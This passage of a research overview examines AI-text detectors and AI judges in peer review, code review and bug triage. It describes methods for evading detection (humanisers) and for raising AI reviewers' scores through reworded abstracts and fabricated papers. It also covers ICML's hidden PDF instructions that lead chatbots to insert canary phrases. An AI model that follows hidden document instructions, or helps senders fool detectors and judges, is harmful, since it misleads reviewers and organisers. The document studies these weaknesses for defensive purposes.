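Under a rule that allows AI only for polishing, every flag in the last two columns is a false accusation. The false accusation rate depended on which AI did the polishing, ranging from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with Qwen, a Chinese open model, for Pangram, and from 1.3% to 9.2% for GPTZero. The researchers read the flagged reviews and confirmed that the AI had added no technical content.

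NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.1% there would mean 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. The larger figure assumes that every reviewer wrote an honest review and polished it with AI. If only a quarter did, there would be about 560 wrongful accusations, still far more than organisers could investigate within a few weeks. A total ban on AI would be easier to enforce against reviewers who delegate everything, but Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written, so most reviewers who broke the ban only by polishing would go undetected.

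Pangram labels fewer reviews as AI when the help is lighter, and more when the polishing is careless. After the researchers accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly on 100 reviews, Pangram labelled 89 human, 11 mixed and none AI. But when they attached the paper to the polishing request, set a generous word limit or didn't ask the AI to preserve the content, the AI often added its own points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results AI. Pangram labelled over 90% of the reviews expanded from notes as AI, although they also contained a person's judgements. Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's claim that 21% of reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated.

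Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, for which they had Gemini 3 Flash revise 642 published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the revised abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues present this as a risk for honest writers who use AI for editing. However, their prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose, with at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. They also counted any score of 0.5 or more as flagged, while Saha and colleagues counted only an outright verdict of AI. The two results are therefore compatible, and the share of edited texts that a detector flags depends heavily on how much the AI rewrote and where the recipient sets the threshold.

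Pangram 4 may do better than version 3.0, which Saha and colleagues tested. The company claims that the new version can tell lightly polished text from fully generated text. In one document it reports a false-flag rate of 0.009% on polished text, but eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* notes that the company's published figures are inconsistent.

### Comparing claims instead of wording

Recipients of a peer review have the paper it discusses, which gives them evidence that recipients in most channels lack. Saha and colleagues generated 45 AI reviews of each paper and measured how closely a new review resembled them. Resemblance rose with AI involvement on average, but reviews with different levels of involvement overlapped so much that a classifier based on resemblance wrongly flagged at least 4% of AI-polished reviews. They also trained a classifier on their own collection of reviews. It beat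 the commercial products when its training data covered the AI models in use, with a false-positive rate of 1.4% on polished reviews. When they left Qwen's reviews out of the training data, the false-positive rate on reviews polished by Qwen was 11.5%.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that different AI models make similar points about the same paper, while people's points vary more. The system splits a review into separate claims and keeps the evaluations, suggestions and questions. It converts each of these into numbers that represent its meaning and looks for the closest match in three AI reviews of the same paper. A classifier combines these similarities with measures of how predictable the text is. The researchers trained and tested the system on more than 20,000 reviews of 800 papers.

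With a false-positive rate of 0.1% on purely human reviews, Sem-Detect caught 76% of AI reviews, against 61% for EditLens, a detector from Pangram's researchers. The margins of error were about 11 and 16 points, so the lead is uncertain. When Sem-Detect also had to recognise polished reviews, it labelled just under 3.5% of them as AI. This was no better than the 3.1% that Saha and colleagues found for Pangram, though the two collections differ. Sem-Detect recognised 91% of AI reviews written by models whose reviews it had been trained on, but only 67% of those by other models, and 65% when the prompts were new as well. It labelled most of the rest as polished, so it missed nearly four times as many AI reviews, but its AI labels stayed reliable.

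### Rewritten text and retrained detectors

Companies sell tools called humanisers, which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. The table shows three tests of how much humanisers reduce detection. *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* reports the results in the last three rows, which come from a Pangram paper.

| Test | Detector | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
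|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, AI reviews | Pangram 3.0 | 100% | 44.6% |
| | GPTZero | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2023–2025 abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| | GPTZero | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* | Pangram, before retraining | 100% | 73.1% |
| | Pangram, after retraining | 100% | 93.7% |
| | GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% |

Saha and colleagues used the same company's humaniser as Karr and colleagues but got very different results. The gap is wider than the table shows, because Pangram labelled another 48.2% of the rewritten reviews as mixed and only about 7% as human. The abstracts were shorter than the reviews, and the humaniser may have improved between the two tests, but neither paper establishes why the results differ. Jabarian and Imas tested another humaniser, and Pangram missed at most 5% of its output in any genre, while GPTZero missed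 between 26% and 77%. A single figure for "humanised text" therefore means little unless it is reported with the name of the humaniser, the detector's version and the kind of writing.

Detectors that rely on predictability fared worst. The three that Saha and colleagues tested caught none of the rewritten reviews. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) ran an open-source humaniser on AI versions of 92 passages from American government agencies. Four published detectors caught 5% to 20% of the results at a false-positive rate of 5%. A general-purpose model asked to choose whether a human or an AI had written the text caught 57%, but at its default threshold it also flagged 24% of the human originals. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small AI model left text no harder to detect, apparently because it added patterns of its own, but heavier rewriting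 cut one detector's catch rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

Retraining recovers much of the loss. The company reports that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanisers. In *IdeaLens*, which draws on outside benchmarks, Pangram 4's catch rate fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points on attacked or humanised text, while that of a smaller open version of EditLens fell by 42.6 points. But retraining comes after the problem appears. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for some weeks, and released version 3.3 to fix it. Until a detector is retrained in such cases, a recipient who relies on it to identify AI text will let slop through without knowing it.

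Catching more humanised AI text can also mean accusing more human writers. Pangram says it has internal models that detect humanised text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag too much human writing. GPTZero showed the same trade-off in the test by Saha and colleagues. It still caught most of the humanised AI reviews, but it also flagged 65.6% of human reviews that had been polished with AI and then run through a humaniser, up from 3% before the humaniser.

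Humanisers can make a text worse as well as harder to detect. Wang and colleagues checked what 11 commercial tools did to numbers, names and quoted phrases. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quotations were only sample phrases, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. If a detector leads senders to use these tools, the texts that get past it may contain more errors than the originals.

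### Short texts and non-native writers

Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of fewer than 50 words, about the length of many product reviews and code comments. Pangram's false-positive rate was at most 2.5% in every genre, and it usually missed few AI passages. GPTZero missed 44% in its worst group, and Originality.ai gave no score for some of the texts. The worst figures are for very short news items, but those groups seem to have contained only nine passages for each AI model, so one mistake changed the rate by 11 percentage points.

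Pangram scores long documents in sections. Saha and colleagues point out that an honest author is unlikely to have most of a paper flagged if mistakes on different sections are independent. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because the same person's style runs through the whole paper. A 3% error rate on reviews of around 350 words therefore doesn't establish the rate for entire papers.

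People writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler constructions, which makes their prose more predictable. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) cites 2023 research that found detectors biased against these writers. Trained classifiers don't depend on predictability in the same way, and Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native writing among the improvements in version 3.3. None of the larger tests above measured non-native writers separately. The nearest evidence is from Saha and colleagues, who translated human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English with different software. Pangram labeled at least 1% of the translated reviews as AI, which matters to reviewers who draft in their own language.

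Karr and colleagues suspect a different bias. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, and scores rose with long words and academic vocabulary. But neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, in any field. If theologians' style were enough to trigger a flag, some of those older abstracts should have been flagged too. Greater use of AI by recent humanities authors explains the difference at least as well, although the data can't confirm it.

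### From a test set to an inbox

Researchers choose how much AI text goes into a test, but a recipient doesn't know how much of the incoming material breaks the rules. The smaller that share, the larger the proportion of flags that are wrong. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia consider a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. They calculate that it would produce 800 correct accusations and 190 false ones if 5% of authors had broken the rule, but 160 correct and 198 false if 1% had.

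Running a detector on real-world text doesn't reveal the true share of AI-generated text either. Duarte and colleagues ran Sem-Detect and EditLens on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and Sem-Detect 5%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The detectors disagree mostly on reviews that mix human and AI work, which Sem-Detect tends to label as polished rather than AI-generated.

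Laboratory senders are also less persistent than real ones. In the humaniser experiments above, the researchers typically rewrote each text, scored the result and did not try again if a detector caught it. A sender with private access to the same detector could keep revising the text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that tests without such senders overstate how well a detector will work, most of all against the people a conference most wants to catch.

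Their main objection is that detecting AI-written text doesn't establish whether anyone broke the rules. A reviewer who writes an honest assessment and has AI correct the English has usually obeyed them, while one who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot has broken them, even if every word of the review is original. An origin detector will still rate the first review as more suspicious. They propose that a conference spell out what each role may do with AI and set in advance the rate of false accusations it will accept. It would then weigh the detector's score alongside authors' declarations and logs from approved AI tools, and the accused could contest the result. They haven't built or tested such a system, and they concede that the necessary records are intrusive and that people will declare less if they think a declaration invites suspicion.

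These tests scored detectors on who or what produced a text, but recipients trying to filter out slop care about the text's value. None of the tests checked whether the texts a detector flagged were worse than the ones it passed. A text's origin was a good indicator of its quality at Clarkesworld in early 2023 and at curl in May 2025, but it stopped being one at curl once competent people were using AI to prepare their reports.

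## Laboratory tests of AI as a judge of quality

When competent people and time-wasters both use AI, detecting AI use doesn't tell them apart, so recipients need a tool that judges quality. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI judges found many of the errors that researchers had planted in papers and code, and the best systems improved within months. The judges were much worse at using what they found to make sound decisions about whether to accept or reject work, and senders who practised on a judge could get higher scores without improving their work.

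### Reading and checking

The simplest quality judge is a general-purpose language model with a short instruction, such as a request for a referee report. It reads the submission and returns comments, often with a score. All its information about the submission comes from the sender. If someone invents experimental results and reports them consistently, the text may contain no errors, and the judge can only assess whether the results look plausible. Good writing is also no longer a sign of careful analysis, as *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out for security reports.

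An AI judge with the right tools can also check what it reads. For a bug report, it can build the reported version of the program, run the attack on an isolated machine and record whether anything crashes. The fake curl report would have failed such a test. For a paper, it can recompute a percentage from the numbers in a table, test an equation with computer algebra, or fetch a cited article and compare it with the claim. These checks give the judge evidence that the sender did not write.

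*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI auditor that looked for four faults in research done by automated systems, including test data leaking into training and reporting only the best of many results. The auditor did about as well as chance with the finished paper alone, and far better with the code and the logs of each step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, put its accuracy at 53.7% and 81.5%, respectively. The sender also supplies the code and logs and could fake them, but a consistent record of every step is harder to fake than a table, and the recipient can rerun the code.

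Checks can also fail without anyone noticing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) repeated an audit of 50 survey papers on AI and found 13 references that were probably fabricated, spread across four papers. The tool used in the first audit had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of those four. Missing records cause a similar problem in security. Developers fix many flaws without public notice, so someone can present an already fixed flaw as a new discovery, and a search of the public databases won't contradict it. Running the attack on the current version would show that the flaw is fixed. But a crash doesn't prove that a flaw exists, since the demonstration program can crash because of its own mistake rather than a fault in the code it calls.

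### Errors planted in papers

Researchers don't know every mistake in a paper, so they test a judge by inserting errors and counting how many it reports. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for instance, changed a statement that a system was trained and tested on separate data to say that it was trained and tested on the same data.

The most detailed test is by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in the text, mathematics, numbers and citations. They spread the errors over three copies of each paper to keep them sparse. Some judges got a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others got nearly a thousand lines of instructions on what to examine. Claude Code, a programming agent, could also run code and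 fetch articles but was not required to. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, was required to do both. The table gives the percentage of errors each judge found. The overall figures have margins of error of five to nine points.

| Judge | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citations | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.9 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
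| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 36.7 | 9.3 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 60.5 | 22.2 | 63.9 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3 | 20.9 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3 | 18.2 | 81.1 | 57.8 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), long instructions | 61.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 53.3 |

Results differed by about 50 percentage points depending on the model, so "AI review" has no single error rate. Two small models that other researchers had trained on real conference reviews found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

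Checking helped most where the models lacked knowledge. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors, against 79% for the same model without tools, because it wrote and ran short programs. It could also have fetched the cited articles but never did, and it found barely half as many citation errors as Skepthical. In machine learning, the models apparently knew the literature well enough to spot many false citations from memory, and requiring look-up gave no advantage. Skepthical's overall lead is also fragile, since GPT-5.5 alone came within two points of it in both fields when given a shorter version of the long instructions.

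Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the judges on untouched copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly wrong, although mathematical flags were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, about seven each, and nearly all were genuine problems or matters of opinion. Such a list would help an author, but it is much less useful as a filter, because when an ordinary paper gets seven flags, some further rule is needed to decide which papers to reject.

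Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers, and their reviewing system found more than 70% of those that undermined a paper's main claim. They then gave the same system papers that had been withdrawn by their authors over a real mistake. It identified the mistake in 16% of them, or 26% counting similar complaints. Part of the drop may be due to subject matter, since the system was built for machine learning and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to match against the system's comments, and the system ran on a 2025 model. Reasoning errors seem hard to find even when planted. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested systems on 115 papers with one planted reasoning error each, the best system reported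 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working notes but left them out of the review.

### Scores and fabricated papers

Filtering requires an overall verdict, usually a score, as well as a list of faults. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, compared six models' scores with human ones on 984 submissions to a language-technology review service, where scores run from 1 to 5. The correlation between AI and human scores was 0.28 for the most consistent model, compared with 0.26 between two human reviewers. The AI figure uses whichever human score was closest to the AI's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A rule that gives every paper 2.5 was off by 0.68 points on average. The best of 30 combinations of model and instructions was off by 0.65, and most did worse than the rule.

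The AI scores were also unstable. When four of the models scored each paper three times with the same instructions, at least one score differed for about 40% of papers. Human decisions are unstable too. Hatzel and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees considered the same papers, and one rejected about half of those that the other accepted. Low agreement with human scores therefore doesn't prove that an AI judge is bad, but it leaves editors little reason to reject a paper on the judge's score. Participants in a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference liked the AI reviews, but Hatzel and colleagues object that this doesn't show the reviews reached the right judgement.

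Fabricated papers are a better test because the correct verdict is known. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write papers about experiments that nobody had run, and three OpenAI models from 2025 scored them from the text alone. They set the pass mark so that the panel would accept about 32% of real submissions, the acceptance rate of the ICLR 2025 conference. The panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style of deception, and up to 82% with a slightly lower pass mark. At least one model raised concerns about integrity for between 31% and 52% of the papers. The model that did so most often still gave passing scores to between a quarter and a half of the papers it had flagged. Newer models would presumably notice more, but a judge that only reads a paper cannot confirm that the experiment took place.

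### Changes to code

An AI judge has more to work with when it reviews code, because it can see the whole program and run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewers saw the project as it stood at the time and did not know there was a bug. In February 2026, the best model identified the bug in its first five comments in 47.7% of cases. By July, the best model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 71.9% of cases, taking about ten minutes and costing about $3 per change.

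Two other benchmarks from 2026 give much lower figures. In Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2*, the best systems found about a third of known defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, AI reviewers found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The gap is smaller than it looks because Pereira and colleagues used only defects that the original human review had missed, and tested mostly older or smaller models. Yang and colleagues' February model found 36% of this kind of bug, and Claude Opus 5 found 64%.

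Neither kind of test closely matches a maintainer's actual problem, and no benchmark here tested whether an AI could pick out the pull requests that weren't worth a maintainer's time. Every change in Yang and colleagues' collection contained a bug, so the results don't measure how often the AI would object to a sound change. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and nobody checked the ones that didn't match the known bug. Pereira and colleagues did rate comments for usefulness, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, scored 78%. But it found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a maintainer who looked only at its comments might think it was doing well.

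The best model also did worse on large private programs, where fewer bugs are visible in the changed lines and more require knowledge of the project to find. It mostly read and searched, and ran code in fewer than one step in ten. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers had relied on a misleading description of the change or comment in the code. Contributors write both, so a careless or dishonest one could mislead the reviewer in the same way.

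### Bug reports

A language model that only reads a bug report tends to accept the sender's account. People who triage reports usually rate their severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers about an attack's difficulty and effects into a score and a level. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested how well language models assign that level to bug bounty reports. The models rated at least 45% of the reports too high under every set of instructions, and in the worst setting 42% of ratings were wrong by two levels or more. When the researchers supplied worked examples, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The researchers suggest the models err because hunters write persuasively, and phrases about what a flaw "could lead to" convey urgency that the technical facts may not support.

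This is a serious weakness for triage, because projects want to move exaggerated reports of minor flaws out of the urgent queue. Models do better with the short, vetted descriptions in public vulnerability databases, whose writers have no bounty to win. In an earlier study cited in *Narratives Mislead*, GPT-5 averaged about 79% accuracy on the individual CVSS questions across more than 31,000 of these entries.

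Public test data can also misrepresent the mix of reports that a project receives. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examines why reports fail, using every publicly disclosed report on HackerOne. Of those 9,942 reports, 14% were invalid, whereas most of the reports that Stenberg counted at curl in 2022 were invalid. A triage tool's precision would therefore differ greatly between the two collections.

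Some developers avoid relying on the sender's description altogether. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) compared ways of ranking findings that analysis software had produced from the code of 1,883 JavaScript packages, and specially trained language models ranked them best. *TianoForge* (2026) is a triage system for a firmware project whose members had complained of inaccurate AI-written reports. It looks for invalid reports, and it can also find duplicates by comparing a new report with the project's archive.

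### Raising the score while the science stays fixed

Many authors can run an AI reviewer before they submit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested how much this could raise an author's scores. They had a language model reword only each paper's abstract, about 3.5% of the text, without changing the experiments or conclusions, and kept the version an AI reviewer scored highest. Scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers tested, counting the best of three kinds of rewording, one of which allowed exaggeration. For those papers, the average rise was 1.31 points out of 10 with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another. The method worked for more than half of the papers that the AI had clearly rejected initially. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

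The effect was weaker on 20 published journal papers. One model's scores rose significantly for 20% of the papers and the other's for 5%. Those papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the judge read.

Hatzel and colleagues tried something similar with whole papers. An AI reviewed each of the 984 submissions, another copy of the same model edited the text in response, and the cycle ran ten times. They also had the model rescore unedited papers to measure how much scores varied by chance.

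| Edits over ten rounds | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The 36% figure is less alarming given that 27% of papers scored higher with no edits. Cosmetic editing helped a modest number of papers, and allowing the model to invent evidence brought no further gain, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the invented evidence clashed with the rest of the paper.

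Wang and colleagues note in their survey of the arms race that if a score changes when the wording changes but the science does not, the judge is sensitive to wording. The change alone does not show whether the rewording manipulated the judge or made the writing clearer, or whether a conference would have decided differently. Li and colleagues partly answer the first question. The reworded abstracts were no more fluent by their measure, and the judges' ratings of soundness and contribution rose more than their ratings of presentation.

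Even so, the two experiments support the warning by Wang and colleagues that fixed tests overestimate a judge that authors can query. The judge gives authors a written list of complaints, which is far more helpful than a spam filter's bare acceptance or rejection. Authors can also repeat a review to check whether a high score was chance. If a wording scores well in six reviews out of six, the judge probably favours it and will do so again in the real review. Li and colleagues needed only about 20 rewordings per paper in most of their tests. They spent about 17 times as much on one paper whose score had been hard to raise, and gained roughly another point.

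Keeping the judge secret offers limited protection, because a sender can test rewordings on a different model that scores text similarly. Rewordings chosen with one model also raised scores from other models, including the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from judges given different instructions. They succeeded less often than with the original judge, but when they did, the gain was about as large.

### What defenders have tried

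Jiang and colleagues told three AI models to watch for fabrication while judging 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. With this instruction, the share of papers that drew a concern from at least one model rose from 57% to 86%, but the share with passing scores also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best model flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. When its only task was to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than chance or only slightly better.

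Jiang and colleagues recommend that flagged papers pass only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would stop a judge from accepting a paper it doubts. At the error rates above, though, senior reviewers would have to look at nearly half of all honest papers, so a conference that adopted AI review to save time would lose much of the benefit.

Using several judges, or the same one several times, reduces random variation in a score. It does less to correct preferences the judges share, as shown by rewordings that succeed across models. Extra effort helps AI reviewers find faults, though not in proportion to its cost. Yang and colleagues got a gain of up to 5.8% by telling their AI reviewers to explore more widely, at about 10% extra cost. Teams of AI reviewers gained 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Pereira and colleagues had each of four models criticise and revise its own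 review. All four found more defects, and a larger share of their comments were useful.

Compulsory checking has the best results so far, as the citation errors in astrophysics show, but it works only if the sender provides something to check. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* therefore recommends that journals require complete logs and code with any paper that an AI system produced. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) goes further and proposes submitting research as a structured package that links each claim to its evidence. An automated auditor of such packages caught every planted error in three serious categories, including fabricated claims and overstatements, but only 22% of experiments that were not linked to any claim. Honest authors would have to do extra work to prepare the packages.

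Most of these researchers want AI judges to assist people, not replace them. In Yang and colleagues' collection, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and together they would have caught 82.1%. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI was better at spotting severe faults. But the combined figure assumes that the human reviewers would have worked just as carefully if they had seen the AI's comments. In an earlier controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers with AI reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

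## Trials and screening at conferences and journals

Conferences and journals have to filter both the papers submitted to them and the reviews that other researchers write about those papers. The big machine-learning conferences now receive huge numbers of both. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, one of the largest, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers in return, so someone who used AI to write more papers may also have more reviews to write, and a reason to use AI for those too.

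### How many reviews AI writes

In November 2025 the AI researcher Graham Neubig suspected that a chatbot had written some of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. They were wordy and full of bullet points, and they asked for statistical analyses that reviewers in the field don't usually want. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews, and Pangram responded the next day. ICLR publishes both, so the company could screen all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025).

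Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The papers contained less AI text. About 61% were mostly human-written, and 9% were more than half AI-generated.

To check for false positives, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 heavily edited. But reviewers in 2022 weren't polishing their prose with chatbots, so this check can't show how the detector treats human reviews that AI has cleaned up. Saha and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with Pangram 3.0, which is based on the same detector. It labelled around 20% of carelessly polished reviews as AI, and over 90% of reviews that AI had expanded from notes. If half of all ICLR reviewers had written their own reviews and polished them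 carelessly, Pangram would have labelled about 10% of all reviews as AI, half of what it found. Polishing alone therefore doesn't explain the 21%, but expanded notes might explain a good part of it.

In the ICLR data, papers containing more AI text received lower average scores, which is some evidence that they were worse. Reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Emi concludes that these reviewers had left their judgement to AI as well as their wording, but hurried or lenient reviewers may simply be more likely to use AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes some of this doubt. At a workshop attached to ICML 2026, 24 heavily AI-written papers had at least one review that Pangram confidently classed as human and one that it confidently classed as AI. The AI reviews scored those papers 1.38 points higher on average. This evidence is thin, but if the pattern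 holds generally, AI-written reviews help AI-written papers get accepted.

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on imitations by the language model DeepSeek, then applied it unchanged to samples from later years. The table gives the percentage of reviews that the detector classified as AI-generated at ICLR and at the journal *Nature Communications*.

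| Year | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2023 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 2024 | 7.32 | 1.74 |
| 2025 | 19.99 | 12.32 |

The detector flagged only two of 3,824 ICLR reviews from the first two years, so it rarely mistakes unaided human writing for AI. However, it was trained on the output of a single AI model and may miss reviews written by others. Its 20% for ICLR 2025 and Pangram's 21% for ICLR 2026 cover reviews written a year apart, in autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, so one doesn't confirm the other. Unless AI use levelled off in between, the two detectors must differ in what they count as AI-written.

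In response to the complaints, ICLR said that detection tools would flag suspicious papers and reviews for its area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers. It would punish people only when an area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. It could then reject the paper or, if a reviewer had been careless, the reviewer's own submissions. Pangram's *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026* describes the company's work with the organisers to identify such texts.

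This procedure protects honest people, but it takes time from the experts whose workload a filter should reduce. At ten minutes each, checking all 15,899 reviews would take about 2,650 hours. ICLR was also pursuing authors who had submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper, sometimes paraphrased by AI. A conference can find those by comparing submissions with one another, whether or not AI wrote them.

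The ICML workshop used a similar procedure on a smaller scale. Its chairs ran two automated screens on all 801 submissions, one for AI-written abstracts and one for fabricated references, and a chair read every flagged paper. They rejected 59 before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the fabrication was egregious. Reviewers still often complained about spending time on low-effort AI papers, so either the screens missed many or the chairs were reluctant to reject them without review.

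### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML used a test designed to produce almost no false positives. In 2026 it had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models completely, and the other, a limited-use rule, let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest points or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either rule was fine.

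The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. Software searched the reviews for them, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was mentioning it.

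The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the test would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Pangram reports that the latest version of its origin detector wrongly flags one in 24,000 human documents. At that rate, a detector would be expected to flag about two honest reviews in a set of 53,000.

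The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues made no claim about the quality of the reviews, and the rejections didn't rest on the papers' merits. Some of the papers already had a full set of reviews, and many presumably had co-authors who had broken no rule. The deletions also meant area chairs might have to find new reviewers for other papers.

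Agarwal and colleagues concede that the test is easy to evade and may catch only the most careless violations. A reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the chatbot's answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

The 506 reviewers who were caught made up about 4.5% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues after the conference, which excluded anyone who had been caught, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model. If these respondents were typical, the test found about one violator in six. It was never meant to catch most of the others, such as those who used AI only to understand a paper or tidy their English.

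NeurIPS, the third of the big machine-learning conferences, also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some reviewers noticed. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which makes some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to win a good review. He changed his mind when he found hidden instructions in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing them online. He suspects that reviewers who didn't know the conference had planted the instructions have rejected other papers. The organisers say they have told reviewers who ask not to penalise anyone. Reviewers who didn't ask may have wrongly rejected papers because of the conference's test, which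 would be a new kind of false positive that harms authors.

Auer also objects that a trap presuming bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks the test blames reviewers for larger failings of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews. NeurIPS has not explained how its version controls errors because it says details would make the test less effective. Some of the phrases The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper", could easily occur in an honest review, so the error rate would depend on how many matches the organisers require.

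### A randomised comparison of the two rules

ICML also used its two rules for an experiment. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either rule and switched a random tenth of them to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban reviewed the switched papers, while the other papers had reviewers from both groups.

| Outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited-use rule (15,191 papers) |
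|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
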